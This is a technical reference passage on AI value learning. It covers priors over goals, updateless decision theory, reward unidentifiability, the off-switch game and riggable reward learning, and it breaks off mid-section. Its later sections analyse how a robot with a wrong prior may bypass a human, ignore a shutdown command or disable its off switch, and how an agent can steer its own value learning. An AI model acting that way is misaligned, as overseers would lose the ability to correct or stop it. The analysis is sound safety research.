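# Priors and utility designs that let evidence change an AI system's learned values

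## Learning values from evidence, and two ways of deciding

Value learning is an approach in AI safety research in which a system works out from evidence what people want, instead of receiving a finished set of goals from its designers. The system starts with a prior, which is a spread of probability over the goals people might have, and a rule that turns later evidence into behaviour. Designers choose both, and some combinations may leave a capable agent pursuing the wrong goals however much people tell it. The subject lies between machine learning and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Most of the work is theoretical, and much of it appears in posts and comment threads on the web forum LessWrong rather than in journals.

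In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah argues that designers are unlikely to write down a good goal just by thinking hard, because even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at finding the correct hypothesis among a vast number when it has suitable data. Ambitious value learning therefore uses human behaviour to infer a utility function, a numerical measure of what people care about, and has the AI maximise it. Imitation is a more modest aim, since a system that copies people can at best match them. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, so researchers could even place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and watch what the person does.

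One commenter on the post objected that specifying values through data is still specifying them. Someone has to define which thing in the world is "the human", how to interpret a person who is inconsistent, and how to choose among the many goals that fit the same actions. Shah largely agreed, and added that researchers should probably not aim for ambitious value learning. The objection seems at least partly right. With learning, the designer has to specify what counts as evidence about the goal instead of the goal itself, and it is not obvious whether that is easier.

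### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave an early formal statement of the idea. Dewey criticised reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises the reward it expects to receive. People do not generally want an AI's reward signal to be high, so he concluded that very capable reinforcement learners would often pursue goals that conflict with ours. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, he proposed instead an agent with a pool of possible utility functions rather than a single one, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has done and observed.

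Write h for a complete history of actions and observations, from the agent's start to its end. To evaluate an action a, the agent considers every history that might follow, scores each by the average of all the utility functions in the pool, and weights each function by its probability given that history:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The agent then takes the action with the highest value. The inner weights P(U | h) are those the agent will have at the end of the history, not its current ones. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a drone that has a sandwich to deliver. The drone behaves sensibly only if it judges each action by the utility function it will have after the action. An agent that judged everything by its current weights would see no benefit in learning more about what people want.

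A small example, with numbers made up for this report, introduces the terms. A robot looks after a garden while its owner is away. The owner wants either a short lawn or a wild meadow, and the robot does not know which.

A *world* is one complete way things might be, including what happens to the garden and what the owner wants. Formal work often represents a world by a program. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), for example, gives a prior probability to each program that might be a true model of the agent's environment. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number. The lawn function gives 1 to a mown garden and 0 to an unmown one, and the meadow function does the reverse. Each candidate utility function, together with its probability, is a *value hypothesis*. The *prior over goals* is the set of probabilities the robot starts with, say 0.7 for lawn and 0.3 for meadow.

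The robot finds a note that reads "leave it alone". The *likelihood* of the note is how probable it would be if a given hypothesis were true. If the owner writes in haste and expresses the real wish nine times in ten, the likelihood is 0.9 under meadow and 0.1 under lawn. The *posterior* is the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence. Bayes' rule gives it by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The products are 0.27 for meadow and 0.07 for lawn, which rescale to about 0.79 and 0.21. Before the note, mowing has an expected utility of 0.7 and leaving the grass 0.3, so the robot would mow. Afterwards, mowing has 0.21 and leaving the grass 0.79, so it leaves the grass alone. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation. Two possible notes and two actions give four policies, including "mow if the note says mow,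 otherwise leave it" and "mow whatever the note says".

Much depends on the likelihood, because it contains the assumptions about people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that people act effectively to get what they want. When they don't, the method treats their mistakes as preferences. In the comments on his post, Shah uses the term "mistake model" for an account of when people's behaviour reflects what they want and when it doesn't. A commenter had proposed that an AI first learn how people want their lives to go, then infer their full values from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this proposal has its own mistake model, in which people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter conceded that he was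 almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

### Uncertain values as uncertain facts

Dewey's formula keeps two sorts of probability apart, one for histories and one for utility functions. It is possible, and for what follows convenient, to merge them. Suppose that some fact about the world settles what people value. In the garden this might be the owner's actual wish. A single utility function then suffices, provided that it checks this fact before it scores anything. If v(w) is the value hypothesis that the fact picks out in world w, then

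U(w) = U_v(w)(w)

This utility function scores the garden in each possible world by what the owner wants in that world. Mowing gets 1 in a world where the owner wants a lawn and 0 in a world where the owner wants a meadow. When the robot reads the note, it learns something about which world it is in, but its ultimate goal stays the same.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this arrangement with a sealed envelope containing a written description of a set of values. The agent's final goal is to realise those values as far as possible, whatever they are. That goal never changes, but what the agent should do depends on the description, so it has a reason to find out what is written there.

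The merged description yields the same numbers as Dewey's. Multiplying the probability of a history by the probability of a utility function given that history gives the probability of the pair, and each pair can count as one world. So Dewey's weighted average is the expected value of the single fact-checking function.

All this assumes that there is a fact to check, and another exchange under Shah's post casts some doubt on that. A person who had led a different life would have ended up with different values, and even the goals a person would settle on from today onward may depend on which arguments they happen to hear first. Shah answered that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and treat any utility function that recommends it as the true one. A commenter found this no clearer than the original notion, since "best" is itself a value judgment. I think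 the commenter has a point, but the formal argument can proceed without settling it, because a designer can stipulate a fact, such as what a given panel would say after a year's reflection, and ask whether an agent would come to serve it.

### One coin toss, two decisions

Once values are facts about the world, how an agent learns them is part of the more general question of how it uses observations to make choices. The garden robot is *updateful*, meaning that it revises its probabilities based on what it observes, then picks the action that is best according to the revised probabilities. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best according to its original prior and follows it whatever it observes. In most everyday problems, the two behave alike.

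Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a thought experiment in which the two ways of deciding lead to different choices. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of this after the coin has landed tails. Omega will not repeat the offer, and paying has no other effect.

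An updateful agent now gives tails a probability of 1. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares policies by the probabilities it had before the toss:

pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

The updateless agent pays. Neither agent has made an arithmetic error. The updateful agent leaves out the heads-world because it has learned that it is not in that world, while the updateless agent still gives that world half the weight.

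Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, generalized the second way of deciding into a theory later named *updateless decision theory* (UDT). In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program that takes its memories and sense data as input and outputs an action. The possible worlds are also programs, and some of them run the agent as a subroutine. When the agent chooses an output for a given input, it chooses that output for every program that calls it with that input, and also for any predictor whose forecast depends on what it would return. Omega's forecast in the heads-world depends on what the agent would do on tails, so the decision on tails has consequences there.

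The version relevant here, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its rule as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a policy, E is one way in which all the possible worlds might run, M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of their doing so. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total before it reads any input. When input X arrives, it returns f*(X). At no step does it revise a probability.

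Despite its name, an updateless agent can still respond to what it observes, because a policy can prescribe a different action for each observation. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule rewards accurate probabilities. The policy that scores best on average, over every possible order of draws, is to state the share of red among the remaining balls: 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated after each ball would give the same answers.

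The explanation, which cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, states informally, is that a decision taken in one state of knowledge cannot affect worlds in which the agent has a different state of knowledge. Those worlds add a constant to the sum and make no difference to the choice. In symbols (this reference's own), where W(x) is the set of worlds in which the agent observes x,

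EU(f) = Σₓ [ Σ_{w in W(x)} P(w) · U(w, f(x)) ]

Each observation has its own bracket in the sum, so the updateless agent can maximise the brackets one at a time. An updateful agent that has seen x maximises the same bracket divided by the probability of x, which is positive and so doesn't change the ranking of actions. The two agents therefore agree whenever an action taken after x matters only in worlds where x occurs. Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition because what the agent would do after tails determines its payoff after heads, so the sum no longer splits into a separate bracket for each observation.

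A further difference came out in the comments on Nesov's post. One reader imagined No-mega, just as honest as Omega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. At Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter used other stakes and got 9/29, or about 0.31.) An updateful agent that meets Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent still weighs its policy by the prior it had before either of them turned up. The theory prescribes this, so a poor prior can continue to affect an updateless agent's decisions after the evidence has come in. Another reader thought using the old prior was obviously wrong, and asked why anyone would use it instead of a current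 posterior.

### Why an agent might bind itself

The usual argument for expecting advanced AI systems to reason like this starts with the updateful agent before the toss. The agent still considers heads and tails equally likely, so it values a disposition to pay at $4,950. It can also foresee that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands tails, which gives it a motive to commit itself in advance. Nesov mentions a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it turns Omega down. Even an updateful agent would then pay Omega, because paying costs only $100.

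An AI that can rewrite its own code needs no third party to bind it to a commitment. It also doesn't need to foresee each such problem, because it can make a general commitment to act, from now on, as it would have wished to commit itself to act. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) uses the name "Son of X" for the agent that results when one with decision theory X takes this step. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories, causal (which looks at what an act brings about) and evidential (which looks at what an act is evidence for), both refuse Omega on the spot, but both would see the value of agreeing beforehand. The same entry warns that self-modification is inherently risky. This risk is part of the reason for studying updateless agents in AI safety. In *Understanding Trust*, for example, Abram Demski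 examines several versions of UDT to find out which properties an agent would keep when it can alter itself, including its safeguards.

The claim that advanced agents will become updateless is a conjecture. It assumes that they will expect to meet predictors, or other agents who respond to their policies, often enough to make the commitment worthwhile, and that they will be able to bind themselves to it. Even then, the argument supports only something weaker than full UDT. An agent "born into" the problem, whose first information is that the coin fell tails, never had a chance to commit beforehand. *Disentangling four motivations* adds that if Omega made its prediction before the agent rewrote itself, a causal agent's successor would still refuse to pay, since the rewriting cannot have caused the prediction, while an evidential agent's successor might pay. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded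 Agency* (2019) includes among its open problems how an agent could be updateless about mathematical facts, as opposed to coin tosses. Some philosophers reject the motive for being updateless. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, sees no independent reason to judge a choice from any perspective but that of the agent who makes it.

If the conjecture is even roughly right, though, it is unclear whether an agent that never updates can learn what people value, because learning seems to need updating. Dewey's agent learns by changing the weights on its utility functions. The garden robot spared the meadow because the note raised one probability from 0.3 to 0.79. If it had made itself updateless before it found the note, it would have kept its designers' first guess of 0.7 and 0.3 for good. The urn shows that an agent with fixed weights can still respond to facts. But Armstrong (2015),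 in *Motivated Value Selection*, holds that learning values is "quite distinct from learning facts", because the agent already has values while it is learning others, and the old ones can affect how willing it is to take on the new. Value hypotheses also may not separate as cleanly as draws from an urn, so what an agent does after one message from people may also matter in worlds where they don't send that message.

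## What a prior over goals settles before any evidence arrives

An updateful agent starts with a prior, its first guess about people's goals, and revises it as evidence comes in. In the garden example, the prior mattered only briefly, since a single note was enough to stop the robot mowing. But in that example the owner's real wish was on the robot's list, the two possible wishes led to different notes, both wishes were scored on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the robot was right about how often the owner writes the wrong thing. If any of these conditions fails, the agent's designers may have settled part of what it will pursue before it observes anything.

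### Goals that start at zero

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that people want puppies and 99% to the hypothesis that they want rainbows. (Where no source is named, the examples and calculations in this section are this reference's own.) It then makes three independent observations, each nine times as likely if people want puppies:

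(1/99) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 729/99 ≈ 7.4

Odds of 7.4 to 1 are a probability of about 88%. The probability is 8% after the first observation and 45% after the second, so a goal that looked negligible quickly becomes the most probable. A goal with a prior of one in a million would need seven observations to reach 83%. If the prior is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

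Designers are unlikely to give a goal zero probability on purpose. It usually happens because nobody thought to list the goal. Suppose the garden's owner wants a vegetable bed and leaves notes that read "dig it over". The robot's list contains only lawn (prior probability 0.7) and meadow (0.3). Say it expects such a note 1% of the time from an owner who wants a lawn, and 2% of the time from an owner who wants a meadow and might be sowing wildflowers. Ten of these notes multiply the odds of meadow over lawn by 2¹⁰, so the owner's requests for work on a vegetable bed leave the robot 99.8% certain that the goal is a meadow.

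The obvious remedy is to give every possible goal at least a little probability. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that anyone could do this in full, because reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations that still let the agent learn whatever turned out to matter. They would also have to decide how to divide the probability in a very broad prior, which gives some of it to very strange worlds (a difficulty that belongs with the question of revising priors). The usual method is to favour simple hypotheses, which raises a different problem.

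### Goals that predict the same behaviour

If two hypotheses make every observation equally likely, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds between them stay where the prior put them. A weaker form of this appears even with a single action. Suppose a person does something that is one of k equally good actions for the true goal, and also one of m equally good actions for a rival goal, with m at least as large as k. A person who never errs and has no favourite among equally good actions does it with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. If the robot's prior for the true goal was b, its posterior is

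bm / (bm + (1 − b)k)

With b = 0.5, k = 1 and m = 2, the posterior is two thirds. When k equals m, it equals the prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a result of this kind, in which the robot's belief in the true goal stays bounded below 1 however rational it assumes the person to be.

Watching the person in other situations will often break such a tie. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a tie that further observation cannot break. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so more behaviour would add no information. The observer then has to split π into a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R)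 is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Most of us would say that a garden owner who mows once a month wants a short lawn and puts off chores. The table gives that reading and four others that fit the behaviour exactly. The second, third and fourth are the paper's "degenerate" pairs, and the last reverses both halves of the first.

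| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it | What a robot serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| A short lawn | Puts off chores | Mow every week |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |
| To do whatever the owner in fact does | Always takes the best immediate action | Keep the owner's habits exactly as they are |
| To do anything except what the owner in fact does | Always takes the worst immediate action | Get the owner to do something else |
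| Long grass | Pursues the opposite of every goal, and puts off chores | Never mow |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. Applying the planner in the simplest compatible pair to its reward function yields π, and a few more lines of code turn π into the pair "wants nothing, follows π" or either of the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little code, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

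Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. If the true pair needs 20 bits more than a degenerate one, it starts out about a million times less probable, and since both predict the same behaviour, observing behaviour doesn't change that ratio. The paper acknowledges that this proof has a loophole, because program length depends on the programming language and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest code. But designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Counting running time as well as length does not help either, and a rule that planner and reward must be equally complex would exclude these degenerate pairs but allow others.

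Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give supporting arguments but no proof. A sensible reading of a person has to say how biased that person is in each situation, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person's judgment can depend on the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple recipe for such a reading without finding one.

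These arguments suggest that the true pair is complicated, but they need to show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, and none of them quite does. That program might itself compute the behaviour from the person's real goals and biases, in which case the true pair would be about as simple as any. One could also object that the argument proves too much, because it seems to apply to physics. An empty universe plus a law that lists everything that ever happens also fits all possible observations, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

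The objection weakens the conjecture, but the comparison with physics is limited. A wrong split between laws and starting conditions does no harm to someone who only wants to predict what will happen. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, we attribute preferences to people to find out what to satisfy, not to predict them better. A robot acts only on the reward half of the pair, so a wrong split changes what it does. The result about opposites also holds even if the true pair is the simplest of all. If reversing it takes five extra bits, the reversed goal starts with odds of 1 to 32 and permanently keeps a probability of about 3%.

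Asking people what they want still requires assumptions about how their behaviour relates to their goals, because their answers are behaviour too and the policy already includes them. "I wish I mowed more often" is evidence that the speaker wants a short lawn only if one assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend assumptions like that. People routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some premises that did not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. One candidate is that people are roughly rational, with errors of particular kinds. Another relies on looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and call because her strong cards make her expect to win. Or she may want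 to flatter Bob by losing, and call because his confident manner makes her expect him to win. The action is the same, but the algorithm behind it would show which estimate she used and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if one knows what the parts of the algorithm represent, and nobody has labelled those parts in a human brain.

In Bayesian terms, a normative assumption is a prior over planners. The likelihood of someone's behaviour, given what they want, is undefined until the designer supplies this prior. It seems that a few fairly simple assumptions might be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann hope, but later observations of behaviour could not show that the designer had picked the wrong ones.

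### Comparing goals on different scales

Probabilities are only half of what an uncertain agent uses when it makes a choice. The other half is the size of the numbers in each utility function. Suppose the agent can spend its resources on making either rainbows or puppies. The rainbow hypothesis gives 100 to rainbows and 0 to puppies, while the puppy hypothesis gives 90 to puppies and 0 to rainbows. If p is the probability of the puppy hypothesis, the agent makes puppies when

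90p > 100(1 − p), that is, when p > 100/190 ≈ 0.53

If the rainbow hypothesis used 1,000 instead of 100, the condition for making puppies would become p > 1,000/1,090, or about 0.92. The agent that began at 1% and reached 88% after three observations would then make rainbows, though it would make puppies with the original 100. A fourth observation would raise p to 98.5%, enough for it to make puppies on either scale.

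Neither scale is the right one. A utility function records preferences, including preferences between gambles. Multiplying all its values by the same positive number leaves every one of those preferences as it was, and so does adding the same number to all of them. Someone who cares only about rainbows makes the same choices whether a rainbow counts for 100 or 1,000, so behaviour contains no information about which figure to use. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this kind of ambiguity in passing and call it unproblematic, because rescaling does not alter the preference ordering. That is correct for an agent that has settled on one utility function. For an agent that averages over several, rescaling one of them can alter the decision. (Adding a constant remains harmless as long as the agent's own actions cannot shift the probabilities, a condition that some learning agents violate.)

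A choice between rainbows and puppies depends only on each goal's probability multiplied by its scale. Raising the rainbow figure from 100 to 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying the prior odds for rainbows by ten. An updateful agent can usually offset this with more evidence. If each observation favors one hypothesis by nine to one, offsetting a factor of ten takes about one extra observation. But if no evidence can separate the two hypotheses, as with the reversed pairs above, the choice of scale has the same permanent effect as the prior. If nothing limits how large the numbers can be, a goal with a tiny probability can dominate the decision through its scale alone.

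Normalisation rules are meant to remove the arbitrary element by putting all the utility functions on a common scale before the agent averages them. A range rule rescales each function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. With only rainbows and puppies on offer, this puts the bar at exactly 50%, whatever the original numbers were. But adding other outcomes can move the bar, even if the agent would never choose them. Suppose cruelty to puppies has a utility of −900 under the puppy hypothesis and doesn't affect the range under the rainbow hypothesis. The puppy hypothesis now has a range of 990, so its gap between rainbows and puppies shrinks from 1 to 90/990, or 1/11. The agent makes puppies only if p/11 > 1 − p, which puts the bar back up at 92%.

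A variance rule depends less on extremes. It rescales each function so that its values have the same standard deviation, a measure of spread, across the possible outcomes. Suppose there are ten outcomes, consisting of rainbows, five breeds of puppy, and four things that have no value under either hypothesis. The rainbow hypothesis gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to nine, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The puppy hypothesis gives 1 to five outcomes and 0 to five, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After division, a rainbow counts for 3.33 and a puppy for 2, so choosing a puppy over a rainbow requires the puppy hypothesis to have a probability above 62.5%. If all puppies are counted as a single outcome, however, each hypothesis gives 1 to one outcome in six, and the threshold falls to 50%. Using the rule therefore requires deciding how to count or weight outcomes, and there may be no neutral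 way to do so.

Bounding utility does even less to put the candidate reward functions on a common scale. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism, every reward lies between −1 and 1, but one candidate may use that whole range and another only a hundredth of it. Designers could instead pick an outcome that matters equally under every hypothesis, such as an hour of the owner's time, and use it as a common unit. That would work if such an outcome existed, but whether one does depends on what people value, which is what the agent is supposed to learn.

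### The off-switch game and a wrong prior

A badly chosen prior would matter less if people could always step in and correct the agent. One well-known argument is that an agent that is unsure what people want will let them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three options:

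- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the robot off (0)

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a worked example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first and Alice answers correctly, there is a 60% chance that she approves, with an average benefit of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which gives 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 18, so Rob asks.

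The general result concerns the incentive to defer, written Δ, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative. If the human is rational, in the sense of allowing the action exactly when U is not negative, then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. For Alice's hotel they are 18 and 8, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 8. Neither term can be negative, so a robot with a rational human never does worse by waiting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to it being bad.

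The proof relies on the human being rational. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to gain from waiting, and if the human might make a mistake it has something to lose, so it bypasses the human or switches itself off. In between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

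Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(C)

where π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, dπ/dU is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The authors give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot does.

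Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want makes it less useful, because it cannot pick good actions to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more options to choose from. An overconfident robot, though, is hard to correct. The incentive to accept correction therefore depends on a roughly correct prior, but a wrong prior is one of the main reasons for wanting an off switch.

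Carey gives an example of what can happen when the robot's model is wrong. A hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot infers θ from the human's instructions, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot maximises 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says and whatever it believes about θ. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, so the human would do better without the robot. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

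Carey's example has an error in the reward function, but he notes that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". Suppose the robot has the correct reward function but a prior that puts too little probability on θ = 1, and the human tells it to shut down after it has begun the risky action. Shutting down is worth 0, and continuing has an expected value of 2 − 52p, where p is the robot's probability for θ = 1 after it hears the command. The robot therefore prefers to continue if p is below about 3.8%. If it thinks that humans give the right instruction 99 times in 100, the command multiplies its odds for θ = 1 by 99, so it ignores the command if its prior for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 2,500. More commands might change its mind if it treats them as independent evidence, but they can't if its prior was zero.

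The theorems about deference do not cover such cases because they assume that the robot has the correct posterior. Carey tries several repairs. If the robot is hard-coded to obey a shutdown command, the human can ask for the safe action first and then shut down a robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the states in which the command works. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for being shut down works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, would still work when the prior and the reward function are wrong, and gives the rest of the system no incentive to remove it.

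Neth's criticism of the off-switch argument applies even to a robot that has no programming errors and reasons correctly throughout. He first points out that deferring is a way of learning, and that some agents do not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off, but his theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent might reasonably doubt that it will always update correctly.

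His other criticism concerns answers that do not reflect what Alice wants. Rob may mishear her, or she may lie or deceive herself. Suppose Rob is more confident than before, and thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more. If the answer Rob hears is wrong with probability ε, whichever way she feels, then asking is worth

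0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. Above that, Rob books without asking. At ε = 2%, even hearing Alice refuse would not change its mind. A refusal still leaves a probability of about 16% that she would like the hotel, and since she might like it a great deal and could dislike it only a little, booking has a positive expected value of about 2.8. As Neth observes, Rob would be willing to listen to the answer and then ignore it, so an incentive to learn is not the same as an incentive to defer.

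How much error Rob tolerates depends on his prior, even when Alice and her answers stay the same. If he holds the earlier belief that the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, the same calculation shows that asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so he keeps asking until ε reaches about 31%.

Neth accepts the defence that a robot should not follow an answer it has good reason to distrust, if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the robot was made uncertain so that designers would not have to write down the correct reward function, and he thinks specifying the correct prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard. Designers could perhaps build the robot to assume that people never give misleading answers, but it would then understand people poorly and do badly at many tasks. He also rejects the reply that failures to defer would be rare, since people mislead each other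 about their preferences all the time and a single irreversible act might do great harm.

Later work mostly refines the conditions for deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation for omitting the robot's learning of human preferences, and models the problem as a game in which the human's choices convey information to the robot. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) again finds that the robot has less incentive to defer to a human who may be irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more favourable to the original argument. It holds that the agent benefits from preserving people's ability to correct it, provided that its uncertainty is well founded and its model of humans is correct. Few would dispute that conditional claim, but Carey and Neth doubt that designers can count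 on the conditions being met.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They note that if the robot could get the same information elsewhere, then even with an accurate prior it might do better to disable the off switch, find out what the human wants, and only then decide whether to go ahead.

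## Making learned values depend on facts the agent cannot change

In the off-switch game, the robot could ignore the human's answer but could not influence it. An agent that learns its goal while already working towards it often has more influence. It decides whom to ask, when, and how to phrase the question, and each choice may affect which goal it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when such an agent has a reason to steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

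The running example is a child who asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The child adopts the reward function R_B if the answer is "banker" and R_D if it is "doctor". (A reward function here is a utility function over complete histories.) Reward is easier to earn in banking, so R_B yields 10 and R_D yields 1, whichever parent the child asks.

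The child picks the policy π with the highest value

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

Here h is a complete history, ξ is the prior over possible environments, and ρ is the *learning process*, the rule that gives each reward function a probability after each complete history. The formula is essentially Dewey's, which scores each history by the goal the agent will have at the end. The agent can therefore gain by ending up with a goal that yields high reward. The formula does not require P(R | h, ρ) to reflect a fact that existed before the agent acted. Treating each pair of a history and a goal as one possible world, as in the merged version of Dewey's formula, does not prevent this if the agent's action determines which goal is in the pair.

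### One learning rule under three priors

In the general case, the agent's policy affects its history, and the history then determines its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues would prefer the environment to determine the reward function, with the history serving only as evidence about the environment. The environment, μ, includes how each parent would answer the question.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable*, given the prior ξ, if there is some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every R and every complete history h

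P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The right-hand side is ordinary Bayesian learning. The agent's actions can change how much it knows about μ, but not μ itself or the reward function that goes with it. The garden robot's fact-checking utility function had this form, and so does the utility function of a non-nosy value hypothesis, which depends only on what happens in worlds where the hypothesis is true.

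*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. Let e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the sum

Σₕ P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can shift the expected result of its own learning. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the average of an agent's possible posteriors equals its present belief, whatever it does to get the evidence.

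The child's learning rule can fall into any of these categories, depending only on the prior. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

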